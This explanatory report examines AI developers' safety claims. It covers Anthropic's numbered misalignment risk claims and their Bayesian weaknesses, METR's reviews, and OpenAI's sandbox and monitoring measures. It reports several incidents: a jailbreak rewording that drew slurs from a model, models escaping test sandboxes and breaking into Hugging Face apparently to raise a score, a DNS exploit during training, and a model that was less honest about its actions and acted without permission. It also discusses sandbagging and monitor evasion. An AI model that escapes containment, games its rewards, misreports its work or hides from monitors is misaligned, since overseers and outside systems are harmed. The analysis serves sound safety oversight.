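An unbroken claim can be far from verified, because a claim counted as covered if the benchmark had just one suitable prompt for it. In the Opus 4.8 test, each original prompt had an average of about 21 reworded versions. If a claim had one such prompt and the model refused all 21 versions, the failure rate could still be as high as about 13%, by the earlier calculation for the invented explosives classifier, compared with 1% after 300 tests without a failure. The 13% figure is optimistic because 21 versions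 of one request are not independent tests.

Moshood and colleagues tested only two models, three subjects and prompts from one benchmark, and they say that coverage and failures may differ elsewhere. They considered 19 failures too few to rank the seven kinds of rewording, although five of the seven produced at least one failure.

### Claims that outsiders cannot test

The researchers could not test 27 of the 56 claims by prompting. Of these, 18 concern internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders cannot reproduce. Another six concern one component, such as a filter, in isolation from the rest of the system. For the last three, the researchers could not think of a prompt whose answer would confirm or refute the claim. The GPT-5.5 card had more of these untestable claims (16 of 25) than the Opus 4.8 card (11 of 31).

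Anthropic's published figures describe Opus 4.8 without the safeguards that Anthropic adds at deployment, but an outsider's request may pass through some of those safeguards. If the request fails, the outsider cannot tell whether the model refused it or a safeguard blocked it. Only Anthropic can turn off the safeguards and test the model alone.

OpenAI's card contains many statements that need evidence from inside the company, including some on subjects outside the study:

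| Statement in the GPT-5.5 card | Why prompting cannot settle it | Evidence OpenAI could supply |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.056% of conversation turns might break the harassment policy, before other safeguards act | The estimate uses real user conversations | Sample size, error rate of the automatic labels, and a later comparison with actual use |
| One monitor detects cybersecurity content and a second blocks high-risk answers | Users see only the combined result | Miss rates and false alarms for each monitor separately |
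| The final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from outside testers | Outsiders have neither the jailbreaks nor proof of which configuration is running | A record of each attack, what blocked it, and the exact version tested |
| Access controls and monitoring protect the model weights | The model's answers are unrelated to how securely OpenAI stores it | Results of security audits and simulated break-ins |

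OpenAI could show the sensitive items to a trusted reviewer without publishing them, but a reviewer with special access may still be unable to verify a claim. After six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final setup because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. The claim that the launched safeguards blocked known attacks therefore rests on the accounts of OpenAI and its other outside testers.

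Moshood and colleagues advise developers to state safety claims as observable behaviour whenever possible. This advice would help with vague claims about how a model acts, but nobody can restate a claim about stolen weights that way. If a developer dropped its untestable claims to improve its score, readers would have less reason to trust the safeguards behind those claims.

### A sentence about one bias test

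Moshood and colleagues' leading example concerns Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.8's behaviour "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The model refused a benchmark request for slurs against one ethnic group. When the program reworded the request and named a different group, Opus 4.8 listed slurs, adding that the list might be useful for education or content moderation. It did the same in all four repeat tests. The researchers count this as a counterexample, and it is their only basis for calling the fairness claim contradicted.

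Anthropic made the statement while discussing its results on BBQ, a bias test that also appears in the GPT-5 card. *BBQ* (2021) describes 58,492 questions about people from different social groups. Some questions give too little information to identify the right person, so the correct answer is "unknown", while others give enough. None of the questions call for abusive language from the model.

Opus 4.8 answered 99.9% of the first kind correctly but only 72.1% of the second, down from 81.3% for Opus 4.7. About 97% of its wrong answers on the second kind were "cannot be determined". Anthropic concluded that the model refused too often, which made it less informative but did not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. In context, Anthropic's sentence is about the effect of not answering. Its opening words, "This reflects over-refusal rather than bias", make this clearer, but Moshood and colleagues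 leave them out when they quote it. They acknowledge the connection with BBQ but read the sentence's last clause as a promise about the model's outputs in general.

The model probably did fail, since it supplied abusive material that it had refused to supply about another group. However, the rewording changed the apparent intent as well as the group. The original user plainly wanted to insult people, while the new request could pass for a question about insults that a group might face. The failure is not evidence against what Anthropic wrote, because a model could name the right person in every BBQ question and still list slurs on request. But Anthropic did leave room for the misreading, because the clause itself states no limit and sounds like a general promise when quoted alone.

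A claim with an explicit scope might have read:

When BBQ questions gave enough information to answer, about 97% of Claude Opus 4.8's wrong answers were "cannot be determined". The test used no system prompt, and thinking mode was off.

A request for slurs could not test this claim, so the study would have found five of the eight claims contradicted, four of them by the single mental health answer. The list of slurs would still be a failure, but it would not contradict any fairness claim in the study. A reader concerned about slurs would have to look elsewhere in the card, for example at the overall rate of harmless answers to harmful requests. That rate was 97.98% without a system prompt, which already allows for about one failure in 50.

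An explicit scope would also direct critics to objections that apply to BBQ itself. *PakBBQ* (2025), an adaptation of the test for Pakistan, gives the formula for the bias score on questions with enough information:

$$s = 2\left(\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}}\right) - 1$$

The score compares the number of answers that match a stereotype with the number that name a person. Opus 4.8 scored −1.37%, which means that about 49.3% of its answers naming a person matched the stereotype. Those answers were often correct because the text supported them. The formula leaves out answers of "cannot be determined", so a model could decline most questions about disabled people and still score close to zero if its other answers were evenly split.

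This matters for Opus 4.8 because Anthropic reported that its accuracy had fallen furthest behind Opus 4.7's on questions about disability and nationality. If the model withholds answers about some groups more often than others, a user could reasonably call that unfair even if no stereotype appears. Anthropic could publish the rate of "cannot be determined" answers for each group to show whether this happens. BBQ is public, so outsiders could also run the comparison.

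## Anthropic's risk reports, organised as numbered claims

The researchers who redrew and tested system cards had to work out what a developer was claiming. Anthropic stated its own claims in its Risk Report of August 2026. It numbered eight claims about the danger of a model acting against its developer's intentions, divided several of them into smaller claims, and gave reasons for each. This structure shows that much of the argument depends on the first claim, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at hiding bad behaviour.

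### From a pilot to a regular duty

Anthropic first tried this kind of document in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which examines whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might, on their own initiative, do something that contributed to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) present the report as practice for possible obligations under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's own rules on catastrophic risk. Until then, the policy's requirements had taken effect mainly for misuse by people.

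The pilot report had three key claims, and Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. With the pilot, Anthropic was probably the first developer to write something close to a safety case for one of its own models.

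A sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Later that month, version 3.0 of the RSP made risk reports a regular requirement. A chapter of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for their timing, contents, redactions and external review. In the first report under the new policy, Anthropic said it expected to publish one every three to six months. It contrasted the reports with its system cards, which come out with each new model and mainly assess the model's capabilities.

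This duty is weaker than a regulator's demand for a safety case, because a poor argument does not automatically stop anything. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including that version 3 abandoned Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. The research group GovAI took a milder view in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about such constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

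Anthropic has also changed how it arranges the argument. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, goes through the evidence by type, then gives an overall assessment, then lists ways that harm could happen. The evidence on whether the model can keep secrets comes about 20 pages before the assessment that depends on it. The August report numbers its claims and puts the reasons for each one underneath, which would make the argument easier to trace even if the evidence were identical.

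### The eight claims

The August report covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI systems automating research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's argument about misalignment is the most formal of the three. The report describes the situation on 15 July 2026 and covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic considers slightly more capable overall. It does not cover Claude Opus 5 because that model came out later.

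By misalignment in high-stakes settings, Anthropic means that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it, unprompted, to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways:

- holding back effort on safety research across the board
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
- planting weaknesses in code that a later misaligned model could use
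- corrupting the training data of later models
- copying itself out of the company and running independently
- running inside the company without authorisation
- undermining research at other large AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

Anthropic sets out to estimate the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment in the two models after countermeasures are applied. It separates out harm that might come through pathways not on the list and harm from misalignment that someone deliberately built in. It divides the rest by the kind of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic already has reason to expect, for instance because it has seen examples. Unknown severe misalignment can be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only on particular ones.

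In simplified notation, with $K$ for known, $P$ for pervasive and $C$ for context-dependent misalignment, the total is

$$R = p_K h_K u_K + p_P h_P u_P + p_C h_C u_C + R_{\text{other}} + R_{\text{built}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the models have this kind of misalignment, $h$ is the harm expected from it if nobody intervenes, and $u$ is the share of that harm that countermeasures fail to prevent. Seven of the eight claims each contain a rating for part of the formula.

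| Claim | Part of the formula | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The models do not have strong covert capabilities | none; it supports other claims | likely |
| 2. Known misalignment would do little harm | $h_K$ | low |
| 3. The models do not have unknown severe pervasive misalignment | $p_P$ | very low |
| 4. Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment would do little harm | $p_C h_C$ | low |
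| 5. Countermeasures would prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | $u_K$, $u_C$ | low |
| 6. Countermeasures would prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | $u_P$ | somewhat low |
| 7. The eight pathways are enough | $R_{\text{other}}$ | low |
| 8. Deliberately built-in misalignment poses little risk | $R_{\text{built}}$ | low |

The table omits the factors $p_K$ and $h_P$. Anthropic rates $p_K$ as high because it has already observed misaligned behaviour, and it gives no rating for $h_P$, the harm that a pervasively misaligned model would do.

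Each term is a product, so one small factor is enough to make it small. Anthropic can therefore admit that known misalignment is common and still argue that the first term is small, because such misalignment does little harm and countermeasures would probably catch it. But the sum is small only if all five terms are, and strong evidence that one term is small doesn't show that the others are.

This makes Claims 7 and 8 more important than their short arguments suggest. For Claim 7, Anthropic argues roughly that its staff thought hard about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and that these were the pathways they found. That is honest, but any team could give the same reassurance before an accident it had not foreseen. For Claim 8, Anthropic argues that building in hidden misalignment would be difficult and that few people would want to, since it would be against their own interests.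 The argument about motive applies better to an employee than to a hostile government.

The ratings are also words, so readers who multiply them can get very different results. Suppose that harm is measured as the chance of a single catastrophe, and that one reader takes "low" to mean 10% while another takes it to mean 1%. The known-misalignment term contains two low factors, so their product is 1% for the first reader and 0.01% for the second, a hundredfold difference even though both accept the same ratings. Anthropic may be right that precise figures would be guesses, but a range for each word would still let readers check whether the ratings support the conclusion.

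### Known and context-dependent misalignment

Claim 2 depends on how Anthropic interprets bad behaviour it has already seen. Anthropic found the examples concerning but not catastrophic, and believes the models were mostly trying too hard to complete the task they were given. It also says it has seen no evidence of covert misalignment.

An incident can be hard to classify in this way. One item on Calvin's list is a letter to Congress about cases in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic wrote that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. A test can be badly configured and the model also too willing to break into things, but confirmation bias could lead a developer to stop at the first explanation. Such incidents hardly affect Claim 2 if Anthropic counts them as accidents of configuration,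 but they are some of the most important evidence for or against the claim if it counts them as misalignment.

The argument for Claim 4 resembles the one for Claim 3, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is weaker, because behaviour that appears only on particular inputs is rarer and leaves fewer traces. Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through one of the pathways, and that current models are not capable enough. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is an argument from inability, and it will stop holding as models improve.

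Part of Claim 5 reverses this structure, because here Anthropic needs several things to go right. A misaligned model would have to make repeated attempts, with enough of them where the company is monitoring, and the company would have to notice at least one and respond in time. Anthropic gives evidence for each step and limits the claim to reversible harm from use inside the company. It has separate sub-claims for irreversible harm, for use outside the company, and for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. This division is useful because evidence that a company can repair damage in time doesn't apply to irreversible damage.

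### Claim 3 and its four sub-claims

Anthropic is only somewhat confident that its countermeasures would prevent a catastrophe if a model were severely misaligned across most of what it does. It treats this as a worst case, and its argument for the second term of the formula depends mainly on Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with four sub-claims.

Claim 3.1 is about earlier models, which Anthropic trained in similar ways to Mythos 5 and Model 2 and so expects to behave similarly. Anthropic has not seen severe pervasive misalignment in any of the earlier models, and thinks it would have if it were there. It concludes that such misalignment is unlikely in the new models too. The inference is weakest for Model 2, because the earlier models were less capable, and behaviour that requires more capability could not have appeared in them.

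For Claim 3.2, Anthropic uses models it deliberately trained to be pervasively misaligned. The training worked, but the resulting behaviour was not subtle, so Anthropic expects that it would notice anything similar. It also doubts that misalignment on this scale would arise without deliberate training. It became less confident about this sub-claim after the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, presumably because nobody had deliberately trained them to do that. Claim 3.2 looks like the weakest of the four, because a model that researchers made misaligned on purpose, and perhaps crudely, shows what crude misalignment looks like but is much less informative about misalignment that arises by accident.

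Under Claim 3.3, Anthropic considers a model highly unlikely to show a kind of misaligned behaviour in deployment that never appeared in training. This is the most strongly worded of the four claims. It is more plausible for pervasive misalignment than for other kinds, because behaviour that occurs nearly everywhere should also occur in training.

Claim 3.4 concerns the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests and investigations for finding misaligned behaviour. Anthropic believes that the assessment works even if a model recognises that it is being tested, and that training has probably not taught the models merely to do well in it. The assessment also provides many opportunities to detect misalignment. Anthropic says that it has stress-tested the process. That is better support than confidence alone, but the stress tests can only include problems that somebody thought of.

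In all four claims, Anthropic infers that misalignment is absent because it has not seen any. This makes the combined case weaker than its different sources of evidence (earlier models, deliberate experiments, training and assessment) suggest. Claim 3.1 explicitly assumes Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which Anthropic defines as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it relies on. The other three need a similar assumption, because if a model could misbehave without leaving visible signs, one should expect its training records and assessment to look clean anyway.

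### When three clean results count as one

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a model is pervasively misaligned, which is a probability of 10%. The reviewer then learns that earlier models behaved well, that the training records look clean, and that the alignment assessment found nothing severe. Each result is three times as likely if the model is sound as it is if the model is misaligned. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after one result:

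$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{misaligned})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{sound})}$$

The fraction on the right is 1/3. If the three results are independent once one knows whether the model is misaligned, the reviewer can apply it three times:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{243}$$

Odds of 1 to 243 are a probability of about 0.4%. If all three results repeat the same information, the reviewer can apply the fraction only once. The odds are then 1 to 27, or about 3.6%, so the risk is nearly nine times as high even though the evidence looks the same.

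Real results are likely to lie between these extremes, and a slightly larger model shows where. Suppose that a share $c$ of misaligned models can hide so well that they pass every test, and that the rest pass each test independently with probability $q$. Sound models always pass. To keep each single result as strong as before, a misaligned model must have a one-in-three chance of passing any one test:

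$$c + (1-c)q = \frac{1}{3}$$

The chance that a misaligned model passes all three is then

$$c + (1-c)q^3$$

If $c$ is 20%, then $q$ is 1/6, and a misaligned model passes all three tests about 20.4% of the time. Each result alone would cut the odds threefold, but the three together cut them only about fivefold, to 1 to 44.

| Share of misaligned models that pass every test | Odds after three clean results | Limit with any number of such tests |
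|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 to 243 | none |
| 5% | 1 to 120 | 1 to 180 |
| 20% | 1 to 44 | 1 to 45 |
| One third | 1 to 27 | 1 to 27 |

In the 20% row, three tests provide almost all the benefit that a thousand would. Anthropic could get past the limit only with evidence that $c$ is smaller. Claim 1 is about $c$, so it is the most important claim in the argument, even though it has no term of its own in the formula.

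The obvious evidence for this claim comes from tests of what a model can conceal. The April update on Mythos Preview has sections on secret keeping and on opaque reasoning (reasoning that people cannot read). But a model that was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) would also score low on such tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect. The tests still have some value, because a model would already need considerable ability to fake a lack of it convincingly. Evidence from earlier, clearly weaker models therefore probably helps.

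The difference affects the overall assessment. If countermeasures failed to stop 40% of the harm from pervasive misalignment, a probability of 0.4% would become 0.16%, and a probability of 3.6% would become 1.4%, before multiplying by the unrated harm factor. Readers cannot tell from "very unlikely" which probability Anthropic has in mind, or whether it counted the four sub-claims as four separate pieces of evidence. A sentence under Claim 3 on how much the sub-claims overlap would help more than a fifth sub-claim of the same kind.

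### The same matter in a system card

Anthropic also writes about misalignment in its system cards. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, it described the model as apparently its best-aligned to date and also as the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, and asked how both could be true. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* identifies this as one of the most important passages in the card.

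In the August report's formula, better alignment lowers $p$, the probability of misalignment, while greater capability and access raise $h$, the harm expected from it. As a hypothetical example, a model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does ten times as much damage each time poses five times the risk.

Readers of the card learn that overall risk has gone up but have to work out why from the surrounding discussion. The formula in the August report lets them ask which factor changed. If $h$ rose, better alignment scores would be only a partial answer, and they would also need to check Claims 5 and 6 to see whether the countermeasures improved. The formula also makes it harder to quote "best-aligned" alone as good news, since alignment is one of three factors.

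The card is more timely than the risk report. Anthropic publishes a card with each model, while the August report already did not cover Opus 5 when it was published. A customer deciding whether to use a new model will usually have its card but no risk report that covers it.

### What outside reviewers accepted and disputed

METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk in the 2025 pilot, after receiving more access than it had for any earlier evaluation. Anthropic (2025) finished the main draft on 20 August, then revised it before publication in response to reviews by its own Stress-Testing Team and METR.

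The Opus 4.6 report went through the same process, but more of it was public. METR (2026) reviewed versions dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with a list of the differences. METR expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the March version, and promised another review if later changes materially affected its opinion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, found the evidence generally clear but said more analysis would help in some places.

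METR was much more critical of the February 2026 Risk Report. In the section on automated R&D, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR, which had also seen nonpublic material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. According to METR (2026), Anthropic again responded by revising the report, and METR expected the public version to reflect the changes. METR's conclusion comes from the updated version of its review, so the expected changes had not removed its objection.

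A risk report can reach a true conclusion through an inadequate argument. In October 2026, thezvi wrote in a heading that METR questioned the methodology of one of Anthropic's risk reports but affirmed that the risk was low. METR could make this criticism only because Anthropic had stated a conclusion and argued for it.

Reviewers do not examine everything, and Anthropic has considerable influence over who they are. Version 3.2 of the RSP, from April 2026, reduced that influence somewhat. According to Anthropic, it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request external reviews and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.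 METR could lose these benefits if a company stopped inviting it. GovAI values the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### The claim about automated research

The section that METR criticised became harder to defend over the year. In August, Anthropic admitted that it was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The tests had presumably become too easy. A developer can use a model's failures as evidence that it can't do something dangerous, but once models pass nearly every test, the results no longer show how far they are from the danger level.

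Anthropic also compared the evidence with a threshold in its RSP, which refers to AI doubling the rate of progress compared with before AI assistance. In the August report, Anthropic showed that its models' capabilities were growing faster than linearly, but judged that the growth had not reached that level.

METR then spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Scripps News, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI. Members of METR's team had some disagreements about this.

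The estimate does not show that the August judgement was wrong, because METR attributed much of the doubling to AI, but not all of it. However, METR compared the rate with that of a year earlier, when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI, while the RSP compares it with a time before they had any. Because Anthropic had named a threshold, it is at least clear that the two sides would have to settle which baseline to use and how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

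### Redactions

Anthropic removes some text from the reports before publishing them, and gives two reasons: the text would directly make misuse easier, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit does not justify. The first reason is easy to accept for, say, details of how to make a pathogen. The second requires Anthropic to judge the public benefit of information that it has a commercial interest in withholding.

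A redaction prevents readers from checking a claim against its evidence. An outside reviewer who sees the redacted text can partly make up for this. For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR and the Stress-Testing Team all of the redacted text and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. The public still has to trust METR instead of checking the evidence, but METR has no product to sell. For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic planned to share the redacted text with its Stress-Testing Team and some external reviewers.

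This works less well if the company can also redact what the reviewer publishes. In the study of Anthropic's research speed, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News. The public was told only that research was "around twice as fast", though the exact figure affects whether a threshold has been crossed.

Numbered claims let developers redact more narrowly. In the invented example of the explosives classifier, the developer would have good reason to withhold the 300 test requests, since some might describe how to build a bomb. It could still publish the claim, the number of requests, who wrote them, and the number of misses, and mark the requests as withheld. Readers would then know which claim rested on hidden evidence and roughly what kind of evidence it was. If the developer blacked out a paragraph of ordinary prose,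 readers might not know which conclusion it supported.

### Admitted limits and Claude's review

Since February, Anthropic has raised its estimate of the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The reasons it listed for doubting its own conclusions included the difficulty of detecting sandbagging, the lessons of the Hugging Face incident, and the fact that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the AI Security Institute.

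The unread transcripts are the most troubling of these. Sandbagging may be hard for anyone to detect, but reading transcripts is ordinary work, and they might contain direct evidence about one of the two models in the report. Claim 2 is about known misalignment, and what Anthropic knows depends partly on what it has read. Publishing on schedule with the gap stated is defensible, since waiting for all the evidence would mean never publishing. But Anthropic could also have said what findings in the transcripts would change its rating.

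The disclosure in The Next Web's headline comes from the report's section on chemical and biological weapons. For 11 months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors, roughly 400,000 a day, without its bioweapon filters. The sentence "we use classifiers to block dangerous biological requests" in a system card would have been true throughout. A claim with a stated scope, such as "classifiers screen all traffic", would have been false from the first day, and comparing total traffic with screened traffic could have exposed it. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind, partly because Anthropic revealed mistakes it did not have to. His condition was that the company was not silently leaving out the worst ones.

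Claude also wrote a review of the report. The review's usefulness depends on what it contains. If it is reassuring, it should barely change a reader's estimate of the odds that Claude is covertly misaligned. A sound model would probably write a reassuring review, but so would a covertly misaligned one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Anyone who relied on the reassurance to support Claim 1 would already be assuming that the claim is true.

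Criticism from Claude is different because readers can often check it without trusting Claude. If Claude pointed out that Claim 3.1 assumes Claim 1, or that numbers in two chapters contradict each other, a reader could check the relevant passages. Human reviewers will miss some of these faults in a 186-page argument, which a model can read in minutes. Claude might still leave out the most important faults, so reviewers still have reason to check the claims it doesn't criticise.

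## Safety cases at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published its numbered claims about misalignment, so anyone could look for weak steps in the argument. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also require safety cases, but mostly as internal documents that senior staff review before the company trains a model further or releases it to more users. Both companies publish their rules for these documents but seldom the documents themselves.

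### Capability thresholds at OpenAI

OpenAI's older rules, set out in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), have two thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

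Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

These rules focus on release. They require the same safeguards during OpenAI's training and testing only if a model reaches Critical, although the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began in a test.

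### How one incident defeats a claim of isolation

OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out complex cyberattacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber requests for the test. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, the models left their sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems for data, apparently to get a higher score. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI later traced it to its own test.

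If a safety case for this test had claimed that "models in the test cannot reach outside systems", the break-in would have made that claim false, no matter how many earlier tests had passed without an escape. It would also have weakened every other claim that relied on the same sandbox. For example, reducing the models' refusals was reasonable only if the models could not attack real targets.

OpenAI could replace the absolute claim with a rate, which a single escape would not necessarily refute. But even at a low rate, a company that runs many jobs may be likely to see an escape. If each of 10,000 jobs had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape (both figures are invented), the chance of at least one escape would be about 63%.

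Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to press reports that the models had "gone rogue". She argued that they were doing a task people had assigned, with access people had given them, and that a faulty reward had misdirected them. If she is right, the incident is weak evidence that the models had hostile goals of their own. It is still strong evidence against the isolation claim, which was only about what the models could reach.

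### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later opened a narrower, more secure route for running code and assessed each job before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also tightened network restrictions, reduced standing access privileges and removed potentially vulnerable shared services.

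OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which it now requires for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within the next 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

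In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job has an identification number, which the system checks whenever the job requests more output. If Control Room breaks down, it denies all requests. The 35 seconds in the title are counted from the instruction to stop. Under the August targets, up to an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and that instruction, so a claim about stopping a dangerous job "in 35 seconds" would leave out most of the delay.

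According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the stronger isolation failed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. If a model escapes, other protections are supposed to limit the harm or alert staff. One escape would not defeat this argument for safety, but the argument needs evidence that the protections will not fail together, because a model clever enough to get out of a sandbox may also be clever enough to get past the monitor.

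### The description of Astra's safeguards

OpenAI's August update also covered GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The affected jobs were to remain paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI also extended the new monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

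This account is mostly descriptive. A reader learns that classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which then examine its actions and whatever reasoning is available. That is useful detail about coverage, but a classifier could inspect every token and still miss most break-in attempts. An argument would need a claim such as this invented one:

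> When Astra uses tools in OpenAI's research systems, monitoring detects at least 99 in 100 attempts to reach an unauthorised system, and staff stop the job before it causes damage outside the company.

To support the claim, OpenAI could plant simulated attempts, count how many the monitors caught, and measure how long staff took to respond. It would also need to estimate how much damage Astra could do in that time. A reviewer might accept the figure of 99 and still reject the claim because an hour is too long.

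OpenAI has shown that descriptive results can stop a release, even when they could not have justified one. In September, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without permission.

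### What a training safety case should show

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI set out a more demanding standard in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, whatever the model's capability level. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

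The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. The guidelines are mostly recommended practices, so the claims in the left column below are inferences about what those practices are meant to establish.

| Claim the case would need | Practices and evidence in OpenAI's guidelines |
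|---|---|
| Training does not reward bad behaviour | AI agents and people review the training data; graders, which score the model's work, penalise attempts to exploit the test |
| Alignment tests would reveal bad behaviour | Tests outside the training run, worst-case stress tests, and checks on whether the model recognises a test, with thresholds for blocking |
| The model cannot leave its environment | Red-team attacks on the sandbox, the research infrastructure and every service the model could touch |
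| Staff would notice and stop a harmful action | Live monitoring that misses little, alerts to a person on call, automatic pausing, and tamper-proof transcripts |
| OpenAI would learn from an incident | A root-cause investigation, a postmortem and public disclosure |

Some of these practices protect the evidence for other claims. For example, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalised a model for writing out a plan to cheat, the model might learn to omit the plan and cheat anyway. Monitors would then have less information for detecting cheating, and a transcript with no sign of it would be weaker evidence of good behaviour.

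A weaker model's failure to escape a sandbox is little evidence that a stronger one would fail, so OpenAI recommends testing containment with checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model in training. Because these tests let a capable model try to escape before anyone knows whether the sandbox can contain it, OpenAI requires a separate safety analysis for them.

thezvi lists three approvers: the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. The guidelines also call for dissent in the form of pre-mortems, exercises in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. This is a sensible way to look for defeaters, but all three approvers are senior managers at the company that wants to train the model. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff.

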